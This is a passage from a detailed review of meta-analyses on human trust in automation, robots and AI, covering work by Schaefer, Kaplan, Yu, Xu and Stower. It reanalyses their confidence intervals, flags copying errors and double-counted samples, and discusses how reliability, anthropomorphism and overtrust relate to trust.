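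How much of the 0.41 comes from such ratings depends on how many of the studies correlated trust with perceived reliability. Correlations with measured error rates would not have this problem.

The experimental average could also be low because experimenters set the levels of reliability close together. Another possible reason is that "automation factors" include an interface's appearance as well as its error rate, so changes that hardly affect trust may dilute the effect of those that do. The 0.26 and the 0.41 may both be accurate averages of different things.

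### How precise the comparison is

The gap between automation factors and human factors needs less explanation if few studies lie behind a category. For the correlations, the published averages allow a rough estimate of that number. The mean was 0.41 for automation factors, 0.16 for human factors and 0.34 overall. If context factors contributed little, automation factors must have had 72% of the weight and human factors 28%. If each of the 16 studies had equal weight, that 28% would represent four or five studies.

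The robot meta-analysis reported a variance of 0.14 among its study correlations. If the automation studies vary as much, the random-effects interval for a mean of 0.16 from five studies is

0.16 ± 1.96 × √(0.14/5), or −0.17 to 0.49.

This interval includes zero, and it also includes the 0.24 from the group comparisons and the 0.41 for automation factors.

A more favourable assumption is that all 16 studies contributed to both categories. The two mean correlations then differ by 0.25, with an interval of about −0.01 to 0.51 if the means are independent. For the group comparisons, assuming 30 studies in each category and the 2011 variance of 0.26 gives a difference of 0.04, with an interval of −0.22 to 0.30. Even under these generous assumptions, human factors could be clearly weaker than automation factors in the group comparisons, or somewhat stronger, so the closeness of 0.49 and 0.53 is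 not good evidence that the two matter equally.

These calculations count studies, not effect sizes. The group comparisons average 5.5 per study and the correlations 3.9, and effects from the same participants tend to rise and fall together. If they correlate at 0.5 within a study, an analyst who treats all 164 comparisons as independent will get a standard error that is too small by a factor of

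√(1 + 4.5 × 0.5) = 1.8.

That mistake makes an interval too narrow without changing the average. Counting each effect size separately can shift the average, because it gives more influence to studies that report many results. If one paper supplied as large a share of the correlations as Ross's dissertation did for robots, and most of them were weak correlations between personality and trust, that paper alone could lower the human average.

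The choice of extreme groups and the small number of studies are enough to explain the drop in the human average, so experiments and surveys need not really conflict. The high automation correlations are harder to attribute to chance, and are probably due in part to people's tendency to rate a machine they trust as capable.

### Implications for designers, and the missing context factors

Schaefer and colleagues present their averages as a foundation for designing future autonomous systems, especially for high-risk or extreme environments. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) cites the meta-analysis as further confirmation that both automation and human factors matter. The evidence is stronger for automation factors, which have at least a medium average in both kinds of study.

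The category averages are too broad to help designers much in deciding what to change. Individual experiments are more specific. Lee and Moray exposed operators to continual faults in an automated system and found that trust reached its lowest point only after six trials. It then recovered gradually, even though the faults continued. Small faults had little effect, while large ones reduced trust for longer. In other experiments, faults of varying size damaged trust more than large faults of constant size. Distrust also spread to other functions controlled by the faulty subsystem, but not to independent subsystems.

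These results suggest that designers should make failures predictable and contained, as well as rarer. They also show that an experimenter who gave the trust questionnaire after six trials would report a larger effect of faults than one who waited until trust had begun to recover. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* describes a similar result for robots. Desai and colleagues let operators switch between autonomous and assisted navigation, and the effect of reduced reliability on trust became less apparent over time.

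The g of 0.49 for human factors would be useful to an employer if it came mainly from training, but much less useful if it came from comparing age groups. Schaefer and colleagues call for more empirical research, and studies that randomly assign training or instructions would help most here.

The clearest gap Schaefer and colleagues name is context, which had too few results to calculate an average. Context includes risk, so they had no pooled estimate of how risk affects trust, although they most want designers to apply their results in high-risk settings. Other research suggests that people are less willing to use a machine when bad consequences are more probable, and that once their trust has dropped, they take longer to switch it back on when the risk is high.

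## Trust in AI: Kaplan and colleagues, 2021

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 65 articles and was the first meta-analysis specifically on trust in AI. It appeared online in May 2021 and in print in 2023, so later papers cite it under either year. One of its four authors, Peter Hancock, was also the first author of both robot meta-analyses. A US Air Force research programme on trust sponsored the work.

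Researchers study AI separately because people may not trust it in the same way as older machines. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* that ordinary automation is fairly static and predictable, and robots work in particular roles and places, while AI is more complex and is used almost everywhere. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) add in *Trust in AI* that AI can learn, and can act in ways that people neither expect nor understand. They still think that the user and the context affect trust in much the same way whatever the technology, and that only the factors relating to the machine itself are specific to AI.

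### Which systems counted as AI

Kaplan and colleagues distinguished four common uses of AI: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles, and algorithms with no body, such as a program that recommends a decision on a screen. They tested whether the use changed the size of the effects. Yu (2025), whose *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* contains a later and larger meta-analysis, says the team drew the four uses from the studies it had collected.

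The earlier meta-analyses also covered robots and automated vehicles. An experiment on a self-driving car could count as evidence about automation in one meta-analysis and about AI in another, so agreement between the meta-analyses may partly reflect shared studies.

The border between AI and automation is also unclear. In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe automation as systems that repeat tasks under fixed rules or commands, and AI as systems that can handle uncertainty and make decisions in new situations. But they group the applications of both together in their review. By their description, a chatbot that matches keywords to prepared answers is automation, but a participant who sees only the chat window may not be able to tell it from AI.

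The paper came out 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so none of the 65 articles can cover trust in ChatGPT or its successors. Kaplan and colleagues cite a 2017 article called *"Alexa, Can I Trust You?"*, and Amazon's voice assistant is a fair example of the conversational AI that people knew at the time.

If the 65 articles were spread evenly across the four uses, there would be about 16 for each. If they were also spread evenly across the human, AI and context categories, with each article examining only one, there would be about five for each combination of use and category. Many articles probably examined more than one category, so the real numbers may be higher. Still, a result for one factor in one use, such as the effect of reliability on trust in chatbots, could easily be based on two or three studies.

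### The six inclusion rules

Hancock (2021), in *Trust in AI*, a talk at a National Academies workshop that July, listed the rules for including a study:

1. It came from a peer-reviewed journal or conference proceedings.
2. Trust in AI was the outcome in at least one of the analyses.
3. The article contained enough statistics to determine an effect size.
4. The participants did not come from a vulnerable population, such as medical patients or people under 18.
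5. The article was in English or had an English translation.
6. The same data counted only once, even if they appeared in both a dissertation and an article.

The peer-review requirement excludes dissertations that never became articles or conference papers. In 2011 a single dissertation supplied more than a third of the correlations for robots, so the requirement reduces the risk that one dissertation dominates. It may also worsen publication bias, because null results are more likely to stay in dissertations.

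The rule about outcomes is looser than in 2011, when a study had to measure trust as the outcome of an experimental manipulation. A survey that correlates people's age with their trust in self-driving cars would now qualify. None of the six rules requires participants to have used the AI or seen it work, so a study of people's opinions about a machine they had only read about could qualify too.

The rules also don't specify how researchers should measure trust. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites Kaplan and colleagues as observing that many studies focused on system performance treat trust as reliance on the machine or compliance with its advice. An average that includes such studies combines measures of people's attitudes with measures of their behaviour.

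Because of the rule on vulnerable populations, the results do not cover patients who must decide whether to accept an AI diagnosis. This omission matters because Afroogh and colleagues list patients' lack of trust among the reasons hospitals have been slow to adopt AI for medical imaging.

### What predicted trust

Kaplan and colleagues kept the three categories of the robot model. They divided human factors into the user's characteristics and abilities, and AI factors into performance and attributes. They examined the task as a contextual factor. As in 2011, they analyzed correlations and group comparisons separately.

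All the categories they examined were significant predictors of trust in AI. So were many single antecedents, including the AI's reliability and its anthropomorphism, which means humanlike qualities in how a machine looks, speaks or behaves. McGrath and colleagues pick out the leading factors in each category:

| Category | Leading factors |
|---|---|
| Human | competence, expertise, culture, gender |
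| AI | performance, reliability, human-centred language, anthropomorphism, behaviour that users perceive as transparent |
| Context | length of the team relationship, level of risk |

"Significant" means only that an average differs from zero by more than chance would readily explain. Significance doesn't show that the user matters as much as the AI, or that anthropomorphism matters as much as reliability. It also doesn't show which cultures or which gender trust AI more.

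The context result is new, because Schaefer and colleagues had found too few studies of context to calculate an average for automation. The finding on risk differs from a later result by many of the same researchers, who found no clear effect of risk on trust between people. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) pooled 338 studies of trust in other people. Three studies of risk gave an average correlation of −0.04 with trust, and four experiments gave an average d of 0.30, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.95. The researchers find the null result concerning because most definitions of trust include risk.

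However, the definitions don't predict that the level of risk affects how much people trust a machine. They describe risk as a condition for trust, so a person has no need to trust a machine if nothing is at stake. Someone could trust an AI equally at low and high stakes and still meet the definitions.

The 2023 paper also gives a reason for caution about single factors. Hancock and colleagues write that they used a random-effects model, but their published intervals, like those of 2011, match what sampling error alone would give. For example, they report an average correlation of 0.22 between a person's culture and how trustworthy that person finds someone else, based on six studies, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.30. The variance of the study results is 0.16, so a random-effects interval would be

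0.22 ± 1.96 × √(0.16/6), or −0.10 to 0.54.

The published interval excludes zero, but the random-effects interval includes it. If Kaplan and colleagues calculated their intervals for AI in the same way, some of the single factors they found significant may not be reliable either. The results for broad categories are more reliable because each draws on more studies. In the 2023 data, the average for characteristics of the trusted person is 0.34 from 76 studies, and its random-effects interval of 0.28 to 0.40 still excludes zero.

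### Why human and context factors became significant

In 2011, Hancock and colleagues concluded that human and environmental factors had little influence on trust in robots. McGrath and colleagues contrast this with the significant results for AI and infer that the factors behind trust differ between technologies.

The team's other work makes this inference doubtful. Their 2021 update on robots also found significant factors in all three categories, so the change was not confined to AI. Hancock and colleagues found the same pattern in trust between people, where perceived trustworthiness had an average correlation of 0.27 with factors in the person who trusts, 0.34 with factors in the person trusted and 0.28 with context.

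A simpler explanation is that there were more studies by 2021. The 2011 average correlation for human factors came from only seven studies. If the true average were 0.16, as Schaefer and colleagues found for automation, and study results varied as much as the 2011 robot correlations did, a random-effects interval would need about 22 studies to exclude zero. Human factors could therefore affect trust in robots and AI equally, yet be significant only in the larger analysis. This fits the view of Afroogh and colleagues that human and context factors work alike across technologies, but doesn't establish it, because two significant effects can still differ greatly in size.

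### Factors that have no bearing on performance

Kaplan and colleagues stress that some of the factors that influence trust have no bearing on the AI's performance. A user's gender, for example, is obviously unrelated to how accurate the machine is. Anthropomorphism matters more in practice because designers control it. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* cites a study by Natarajan and Gombolay in which a robot's anthropomorphism and behaviour were significant predictors of people's trust and compliance.

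Anthropomorphism might still work through beliefs about performance. In Hoff and Bashir's model, as McGrath and colleagues describe it, a machine's appearance and communication style affect trust only to the extent that people think they affect performance. For instance, a humanlike voice might make an AI seem more competent without changing its error rate. Researchers could examine this by giving two groups the same AI with different voices, asking about perceived ability and trust, and checking how much of the difference in trust remains after accounting for perceived ability. Anthropomorphism could have a significant pooled effect whether or not it works through perceived ability.

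Under both explanations, trust can rise even if the machine doesn't improve. That may help if people have been refusing to use a good system. If they already trust a system more than they should, a friendlier voice will probably lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

Kaplan and colleagues write that designers can use their findings to build systems that elicit more or less trust, "as they require". But the level of trust a designer wants may not be good for the user. Hancock acknowledged this at the workshop, warning that the team's model could be used to increase trust "even in malevolent systems". A fraudulent investment chatbot, for example, could win customers' trust with warm, humanlike language without giving them better advice, whereas a designer who wins trust through reliability at least has to make the machine more reliable.

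### Hancock's cautions about the evidence

Hancock also told the workshop that rigorous research on trust in AI was "threadbare". Hancock said that a meta-analysis is only as useful as the studies in it, and that more studies were needed to stabilise the results. Teamwork between people and AI and the effects of context were perhaps the most neglected subjects, so the finding that context was a significant predictor of trust rested on some of the weakest evidence.

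The National Academies report similarly finds too little research on how organisations and social relations affect trust in AI. It gives the example of a military AI that has more information than the people working with it. They may distrust it even though it performs well, because its actions conflict with the part of the situation they can see. A typical experiment with one person and one decision aid would miss this kind of distrust.

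Hancock still considered reliability critical to trust in AI but asked how researchers could establish objective levels of it. An experimenter can set the reliability of an ordinary decision aid, but an AI's error rate can change in situations unlike those in its training, a problem the National Academies committee calls concept drift. A system that is right 90% of the time in a laboratory may do much worse in use, and if neither the user nor the researcher knows by how much, even a precise pooled effect of reliability would be hard to apply.

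Hancock's last concern was that some AI systems may act too quickly for people to decide whether to trust them. A questionnaire could still record what people think of such a system afterwards, but their trust could not have affected what the system had already done.

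## Trust in AI with finer categories: Yu, 2025

The first essay in Yu's doctoral thesis contains a meta-analysis of 104 articles on trust in AI, compared with 65 in the one by Kaplan and colleagues. It also divides the antecedents of trust more finely, giving average correlations for 30 factors, including the quality of an AI's information and the user's age.

A search of seven databases for work published up to April 2023 produced 1,191 records, including 236 articles about individual people's trust in AI. Yu excluded 67 of these because they lacked the statistics needed to calculate a correlation, and others for reasons such as having no data. The remaining 104 articles contain 120 independent studies and 592 effect sizes. Yu and a coauthor both coded 30% of the articles, agreed closely, and then divided the rest between them.

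The meta-analysis covers studies of systems such as voice assistants, customer-service chatbots, medical diagnosis aids and programs that screen job applicants. It leaves out generative AI such as ChatGPT, because data collection ended before academics had published much about it. Yu counts beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour as trust, but records which of these each study measured.

### Correcting for unreliable measurement

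Yu corrects each correlation for unreliable measurement, which turns r into ρ. How much a correlation rises depends on how the researchers obtained their data. Suppose a survey finds r = 0.30 between a questionnaire about an AI's usefulness, with a reliability of 0.80, and a trust questionnaire with a reliability of 0.88. The corrected correlation is

0.30/√(0.80 × 0.88) = 0.36.

An experiment might find the same r of 0.30 between the AI's accuracy, which the researchers set themselves, and the same trust questionnaire. Yu gives manipulated variables a reliability of 1, so the corrected correlation would be only 0.30/√0.88, or 0.32. Yu also gives behaviour a reliability of 1, so if the researchers had instead recorded how often people took the AI's advice, the correlation would have stayed at 0.30.

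The correction therefore raises survey results more than experimental ones. Single-question ratings also get a reliability of 1, although one question is usually a noisier measure than a full scale. The adjustments are modest, and the largest in the table below is from 0.58 to 0.65.

### The main correlations

| Factor | k | r | ρ | 95% confidence interval | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
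| Attitude to technology | 8 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 0.18 to 1.11 |
| Social influence | 9 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.71 |
| Information quality | 23 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 | 0.04 to 0.70 |
| Anthropomorphism | 27 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Transparency | 66 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| Propensity to trust | 12 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 | −0.09 to 0.58 |
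| Attitude to AI | 20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.36 | −0.07 to 0.56 |
| Performance | 68 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.56 |
| Experience with AI | 24 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | −0.14 to 0.54 |
| Gender | 17 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.15 |
| Education | 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.13 | −0.16 to 0.18 |
| Age | 22 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 | −0.14 to 0.12 |

Unlike the intervals that Hancock and colleagues published in 2011, these confidence intervals allow for differences between studies. For attitude to technology, the standard deviation of the true correlations is 0.33, and

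0.65 ± 2.36 × 0.33/√8 gives 0.37 to 0.93,

which matches the published interval and includes the larger multiplier for a small number of studies.

The true correlations often vary widely. For performance, the middle 80% range from −0.09 to 0.56, so an AI's performance may be strongly related to trust in one setting and unrelated in another. The range for attitude to technology has an upper limit of 1.11, which is impossible for a correlation and suggests that eight results are too few to estimate the spread well.

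Attitude to technology covers traits such as affinity for technology and willingness to try new devices. Yu recommends that organisations foster positive attitudes to technology before they introduce AI. The correlation gives limited support for this advice, because people may say they like technology because they already trust AI. Attitude to technology in general also has a much higher correlation with trust (0.65) than attitude to AI does (0.25), which is odd. The AI category mixes general trust in AI with people's theories about AI and their sense of threat from it, which may explain its lower average correlation.

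Social influence is the user's impression that people important to them think they should use the AI. Its correlation with trust is high and its interval is narrow, though this correlation also comes largely from people's own ratings.

The figure for propensity to trust depends heavily on two results. Some studies did not report how reliable their questionnaires were, and Yu filled the gaps with average reliabilities from other studies. Without the studies that needed this step, the correlation is 0.12, from ten results with 2,363 participants. The two extra results bring in 1,050 participants and raise it to 0.25. If weight follows sample size, they must average about

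(0.25 × 3,413 − 0.12 × 2,363)/1,050 = 0.54.

So most of the evidence suggests that the link between a general readiness to trust and trust in AI is weaker than the headline number indicates.

Age, gender and education have average correlations with trust near zero. The credibility intervals are fairly narrow, so these averages are less likely than those in the 2011 robot data to hide strong effects in opposite directions. Age might still matter in particular settings, but it is a poor general predictor. Yu nonetheless describes age as negatively associated with trust and proposes research on how older employees develop it. The correlation for age is −0.01, with an interval that includes zero, which is weak evidence that older employees trust AI less.

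### Performance and perceived ability

Trust has a correlation of 0.24 with performance but 0.70 with perceived ability (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.79). The two factors sound almost identical, since Yu defines performance as the AI's competency at its assigned task.

Perceived ability and performance differ in where the data come from. Perceived ability is one of three beliefs about trustworthiness in the model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. The other two, benevolence and integrity, have much lower correlations. Researchers measure perceived ability by asking users whether they agree, for example, that the AI is "very capable and proficient". The performance category includes both accuracy that experimenters set and users' ratings of the AI's usefulness and the quality of the system, so it mixes what the AI does with what people think of it.

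Some of the 0.70 probably comes from similar wording, since one of Yu's example trust questionnaires includes the statement that the AI seems to be very reliable. The automation surveys may have the same problem. The 0.70 is also based on only eight results, compared with 68 for performance.

A survey of 2,187 people in China, *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found a similar pattern. It examined 19 factors, and warmth and competence mattered most among those relating to the AI. The survey was cross-sectional, so the direction of cause is again unclear.

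Comparing study designs helps to separate the machine's actual performance from the user's opinion of it. Yu finds an average correlation between performance and trust of 0.36 in correlational studies and 0.15 in experiments. The overall correlation of 0.24 is close to the average of these two weighted by number of participants. The experimental correlation of 0.15 is equivalent to a standardized difference (d) of about 0.3 between two groups of equal size, which is a modest effect.

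The two results can be reconciled by assuming that better performance raises trust only by making people think the AI is more able, and that perceived ability affects trust as strongly as 0.70. The performance differences in the experiments would then have a correlation of only 0.15/0.70, or 0.21, with perceived ability, and would explain about 5% of the variation in it. On these assumptions, people's beliefs about the AI's ability strongly affect their trust, but the changes researchers make to the AI do little to alter those beliefs. If wording inflates the 0.70, the link between the AI's performance and perceived ability could be stronger.

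### Study design, trust measure and setting

Yu also compares the performance correlation across ways of measuring trust and across settings:

| Results for performance | k | ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational studies | 38 | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.47 |
| Experiments | 29 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| Trust as attitude | 42 | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| Trust as intention | 8 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.41 |
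| Trust as behaviour | 13 | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Offline studies | 7 | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Online studies | 51 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.28 |

The correlation is twice as high when trust is measured as an attitude as when it is measured as behaviour, and Yu calls this difference significant because the intervals barely meet. But the meta-regressions, which test differences directly, showed no significant effect of the trust measure for any factor. For performance, they also showed no significant effect of study design or setting.

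The result for study design is hard to reconcile with the averages. If the two groups of results are independent, the difference of 0.21 has a standard error of

√(0.32²/38 + 0.13²/29) = 0.057,

so it lies 3.7 standard errors from zero. Weighting may explain the conflict. Yu's averages give each study weight in proportion to its sample, while a random-effects meta-regression treats large and small studies more equally. If the highest correlations came from a few large surveys, the gap would shrink under more equal weights.

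The comparisons also overlap, because surveys mostly record attitudes while experiments can record behaviour. The difference between attitude and behaviour may therefore partly reflect the difference between surveys and experiments. The offline average comes from seven results with 638 participants in total, compared with 22,001 participants online. People may judge an AI's performance better when they use it in person, but there are too few offline studies to establish that.

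Other factors also correlate more strongly with trust in correlational studies than in experiments. For transparency, the correlation is 0.47 in correlational studies and 0.25 in experiments. The corresponding figures are 0.42 and 0.09 for interaction quality, and 0.47 and 0.09 for experience with AI. The last two differences are significant in meta-regression. Schaefer and colleagues found the same pattern for automation factors, and a general liking for the technology could again explain it.

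Whether an AI or a human performs the task correlates at 0.47 with trust as behaviour but only 0.07 with trust as an attitude, one of the largest differences between trust measures. Yu doesn't state whether the AI or the human has the higher code, so a reader can't tell which of them a positive correlation favours.

### Intervals copied to the wrong factors

Several numbers in Yu's text differ from those in the tables, apparently because of copying mistakes. For example, the text gives a correlation of 0.25 (interval 0.20 to 0.30) for experience with AI in experiments, but those are the figures for transparency. The table gives 0.09 (interval 0.00 to 0.18) for experience.

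The overall average confirms the table. The correlational studies had 2,073 participants and the experiments 4,851, so

(0.47 × 2,073 + 0.09 × 4,851)/6,924 = 0.20,

which is the published overall correlation. With 0.25 for the experiments, it would be 0.32. The mistake matters because it hides how weak the experimental evidence on experience is.

The text also gives the wrong interval for the correlation between conscientiousness and trust as behaviour. It reports a correlation of −0.12 with an interval from 0.04 to 0.41, which does not contain −0.12. That interval belongs to performance and trust as intention, and the correct one in the table is −0.24 to 0.00. For experience with technology, the text gives 0.06 to 0.15, the interval for agreeableness, instead of 0.02 to 0.17. An appendix also lists education's interval for age. Because of these errors, the main tables are a safer source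 than the text or the appendix.

### Robots, chatbots and algorithms without a body

Glikson and Woolley (2020), in *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish robotic, virtual and embedded AI. Robotic AI has a physical body. Virtual AI has an identity but no body, as with a chatbot or avatar, and embedded AI has neither, as with an algorithm inside a website. Yu found that this difference in form, called embodiment, changed three correlations with trust:

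| Factor | Robotic | Virtual | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.23) | 0.28 (0.06 to 0.50) | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.24) |
| Experience with AI | – | 0.39 (0.09 to 0.70) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19) |
| Age | – | 0.15 (−0.17 to 0.47) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |

All three differences are significant in meta-regression, but some are based on very little evidence. The robotic figure comes from three results with 213 participants, and the virtual figure for age also comes from three results. Yu tested four moderators on many factors and reports only the notable differences, so a few of these could be due to chance.

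The first row suggests that people's general opinion of AI is more closely related to their trust when the AI is a robot. This doesn't mean that people trust robots more than algorithms, since a correlation can be high whether average trust is high or low. But Yu links the result to research in which a physical body makes people appreciate AI more, which is a claim about average trust.

Yu describes a review in which Glikson and Woolley suggest that low reliability may damage trust in embedded AI more than trust in robots. The published comparisons include no such difference, either because there were too few robot studies to test it or because the results were similar.

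### When people who trust the AI do worse

Yu found enough results to pool for only one consequence of trust, how well people perform a task with an AI's help. Across two articles, the corrected correlation is −0.38, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to −0.26, so people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each and replace it with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. The researchers simulated an AI with a lookup table so that they could control its mistakes, and it identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Hoping to make others think harder, the researchers had them decide first, wait 30 seconds or ask for the suggestion. Afterwards, participants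 rated their trust with a single question.

Higher trust was correlated with worse performance on the meals that the AI got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues report no such correlation for the meals it got right. Without AI, participants picked the right ingredient in 42% of all meals and in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75% on all meals but 0% on those it got wrong.

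The actual participants fell between these extremes. With AI help, they picked the right ingredient in 56% or 57% of all meals, depending on the interface. On the meals the AI got wrong, they were right only 8% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% when they had to think first. The AI helped on balance, even though its wrong suggestions misled people.

The correlation doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes. Participants rated their trust after the task, so those who caught the AI's errors may have answered better and then trusted it less. This would fit the finding that, on the choice of ingredient to remove, trust was related to following the AI's wrong suggestions but not its correct ones. People who enjoy demanding thought performed better and reported slightly less trust, although the difference in trust was not significant.

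The other article, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), describes a virtual mushroom hunt with 410 participants. They had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones, with help from an AI app that classified pictures. According to Yu, participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to misclassify mushrooms. Leichtmann and colleagues also found that people who saw explanations of the AI's classifications performed better and had more appropriate levels of trust. Teaching people how the AI worked did not affect their performance.

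Yu's pooled estimate seems to count each of two samples twice. It covers four results and 1,218 participants, exactly double the combined size of the samples (410 and 199). Counting them twice makes the evidence look larger than it is and the confidence interval too narrow. The appendix of included articles also omits Buçinca and colleagues, although the discussion names their experiment as a source of the result.

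Yu reads the negative correlation as a sign of overtrust, but advises caution because the benefit of working with an AI depends on the task and on how well the person and the AI each perform alone. Yu also cites a study outside the meta-analysis, by Kong and colleagues, in which trust in AI was positively related to performance at work.

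## Human-like design and explanations: meta-analyses of single factors

Yu's average of 0.32 for anthropomorphism covers almost anything human-like about an AI, so designers can't use it to learn whether a face matters more than a voice. Other researchers have pooled studies of one factor at a time. Some list the conditions each experiment compared, so readers can check whether it varied that factor.

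### Human-like cues in robots and chatbots

Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, pooled 44 comparisons of trust in machines with different social cues. Social cues are features, such as a voice, a gesture or a smile, that people normally take as signs of another person. The original researchers set the cues themselves, so the averages don't depend on users' ratings of how human the machine seemed. A positive r means people trusted the more human-like version more.

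Several papers reported only that a difference was not significant. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated each average twice, first counting these differences as zero and then leaving them out. The first average is the better guess, because leaving out null results inflates an average.

| Cue | r, null results as zero (comparisons) | r, null results left out (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 (44) | 0.17 (35) |
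| Language | 0.22 (7) | 0.22 (7) |
| Movement | 0.20 (8) | 0.31 (4) |
| Face | 0.17 (6) | 0.28 (4) |
| Voice | 0.13 (8) | 0.13 (8) |
| Appearance | 0.10 (13) | 0.12 (11) |
| Other | 0.08 (2) | 0.34 (1) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that language, movement and faces tend to affect trust more than voice and appearance do. To test these differences, they treat everyone in a category as participants in one large study, which ignores the variation between studies. They also use a one-sided threshold. The difference between language and voice is 1.90 standard errors, just short of the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96.

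A bigger problem is that many of the comparisons varied something other than human-likeness. One of the seven language comparisons compares a robot that makes errors with one that doesn't, which is a difference in performance. Another compares a transparent way of speaking with a control. Without these two, the average for language falls from 0.22 to 0.16.

The largest movement effect comes from comparing a robot's smooth and shaky movement. A shaking robot may look less human, but it may also look broken. Leaving out this comparison lowers the average effect of movement from 0.20 to 0.11, or from 0.31 to 0.22 in the second version.

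The estimate for appearance changes most. Of its 13 comparisons, two, with 350 participants in total, relate trust to the body size of a computer character, and a third compares a human-like agent with no agent at all. The other ten are mostly fair tests of a more human look against a more mechanical one. Their weighted average is 0.02, or 0.03 without the null results. These ten comparisons provide hardly any evidence that looking human makes a machine more trusted.

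The word "robot" also applies only loosely, since just two of the eight voice comparisons used a physical robot and the rest used on-screen characters or voice assistants. Cues had larger effects on trust when a robot was physically present, but Xu and colleagues tested seven such moderators on at most 44 results. Deeks and colleagues advise ten results per moderator, which would require 70. Xu and colleagues also infer that women respond to social cues more than men do, because effects were larger in samples with more women, but those samples may have differed in other ways.

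### Human-likeness as built and as perceived

A designer can make a robot more human-like without users seeing it that way. In an experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay, participants took a timed maths quiz with hints from various robots. Some robots were always right, while others made mistakes and then apologised, blamed the user or showed indifference. Xu and colleagues report that trust did not differ significantly between the human-like and the mechanical robots. But participants who saw their robot as more human-like tended to trust it more. Perhaps the robots' behaviour affected both trust and how human-like they seemed, or people saw a robot as more human-like because they already trusted it.

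This difference limits what designers can take from *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021), a large meta-analysis of service robots. It treats anthropomorphism mainly as an impression that customers form, and its main outcome is their intention to use the robot. The link between the two depends on the robot's gender and on the kind of service, for example whether the service is for customers' belongings or, like teaching, for their minds. When the same customers report both, a link doesn't show that a more human-like design would bring in more users.

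Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch published another meta-analysis of human-like robot design in the same year. In a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, Roesler says that human-like design can lower trust when a robot does practical work, as in industry. That fits the small average effect of appearance, since a cue that raises trust in a robot receptionist but lowers it in a robot arm would have little effect overall.

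An average could also be small because the effect reverses. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they look almost human and seem eerie. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, could not settle whether this happens, because few studies used highly human-like robots. It also pooled general impressions of robots, such as likeability, rather than trust.

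Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust without pooling their results. Many found that eeriness lowered trust, and others found no effect. Most of the studies used still images or hypothetical situations, so participants had little at stake and could not see how well the machine performed. The review also describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants received advice during a task. Participants reported more trust when the adviser looked more human, but how far they trusted its advice in practice depended on how good the advice was.

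A fair test of human-likeness also needs to compare machines with human employees. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) point out that giving a chatbot a name may improve customers' responses, and that researchers have taken this as a benefit of human-likeness. But customers also respond better to human employees who give their names. If a name helps both equally, it makes the service more personal without making the machine seem more human. An experiment that tests only machines can't distinguish these explanations.

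### Children's trust in a robot's competence and in its word

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of trust that most meta-analyses combine. Competency trust is a child's belief that a robot is capable or reliable. Researchers measure it, for example, by asking whether the robot was helpful or by seeing whether a child accepts the robot's name for an unfamiliar object. Social trust is a child's belief that a robot will keep its word. Measures of social trust include whether a child would tell the robot a secret and how much the child reveals in conversation, although a talkative child may reveal a lot to anyone.

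The 20 studies covered children from 3 to 17, with an average age of about 8. Stower and colleagues coded one condition in each comparison as more human-like and the other as more robot-like, so a positive d means more trust in the human-like condition. They first analysed the two kinds of trust separately and then together:

| Kind of trust | d, analysed separately | d, analysed together |
|---|---|---|
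| Social | 0.18 (−0.02 to 0.38) | 0.18 (−0.05 to 0.40) |
| Competency | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | −0.26 (−0.45 to −0.07) |

Stower and colleagues tentatively conclude from the joint analysis that human-like attributes reduce children's trust in a robot's competence. They suggest that a human-like robot raises expectations it then fails to meet.

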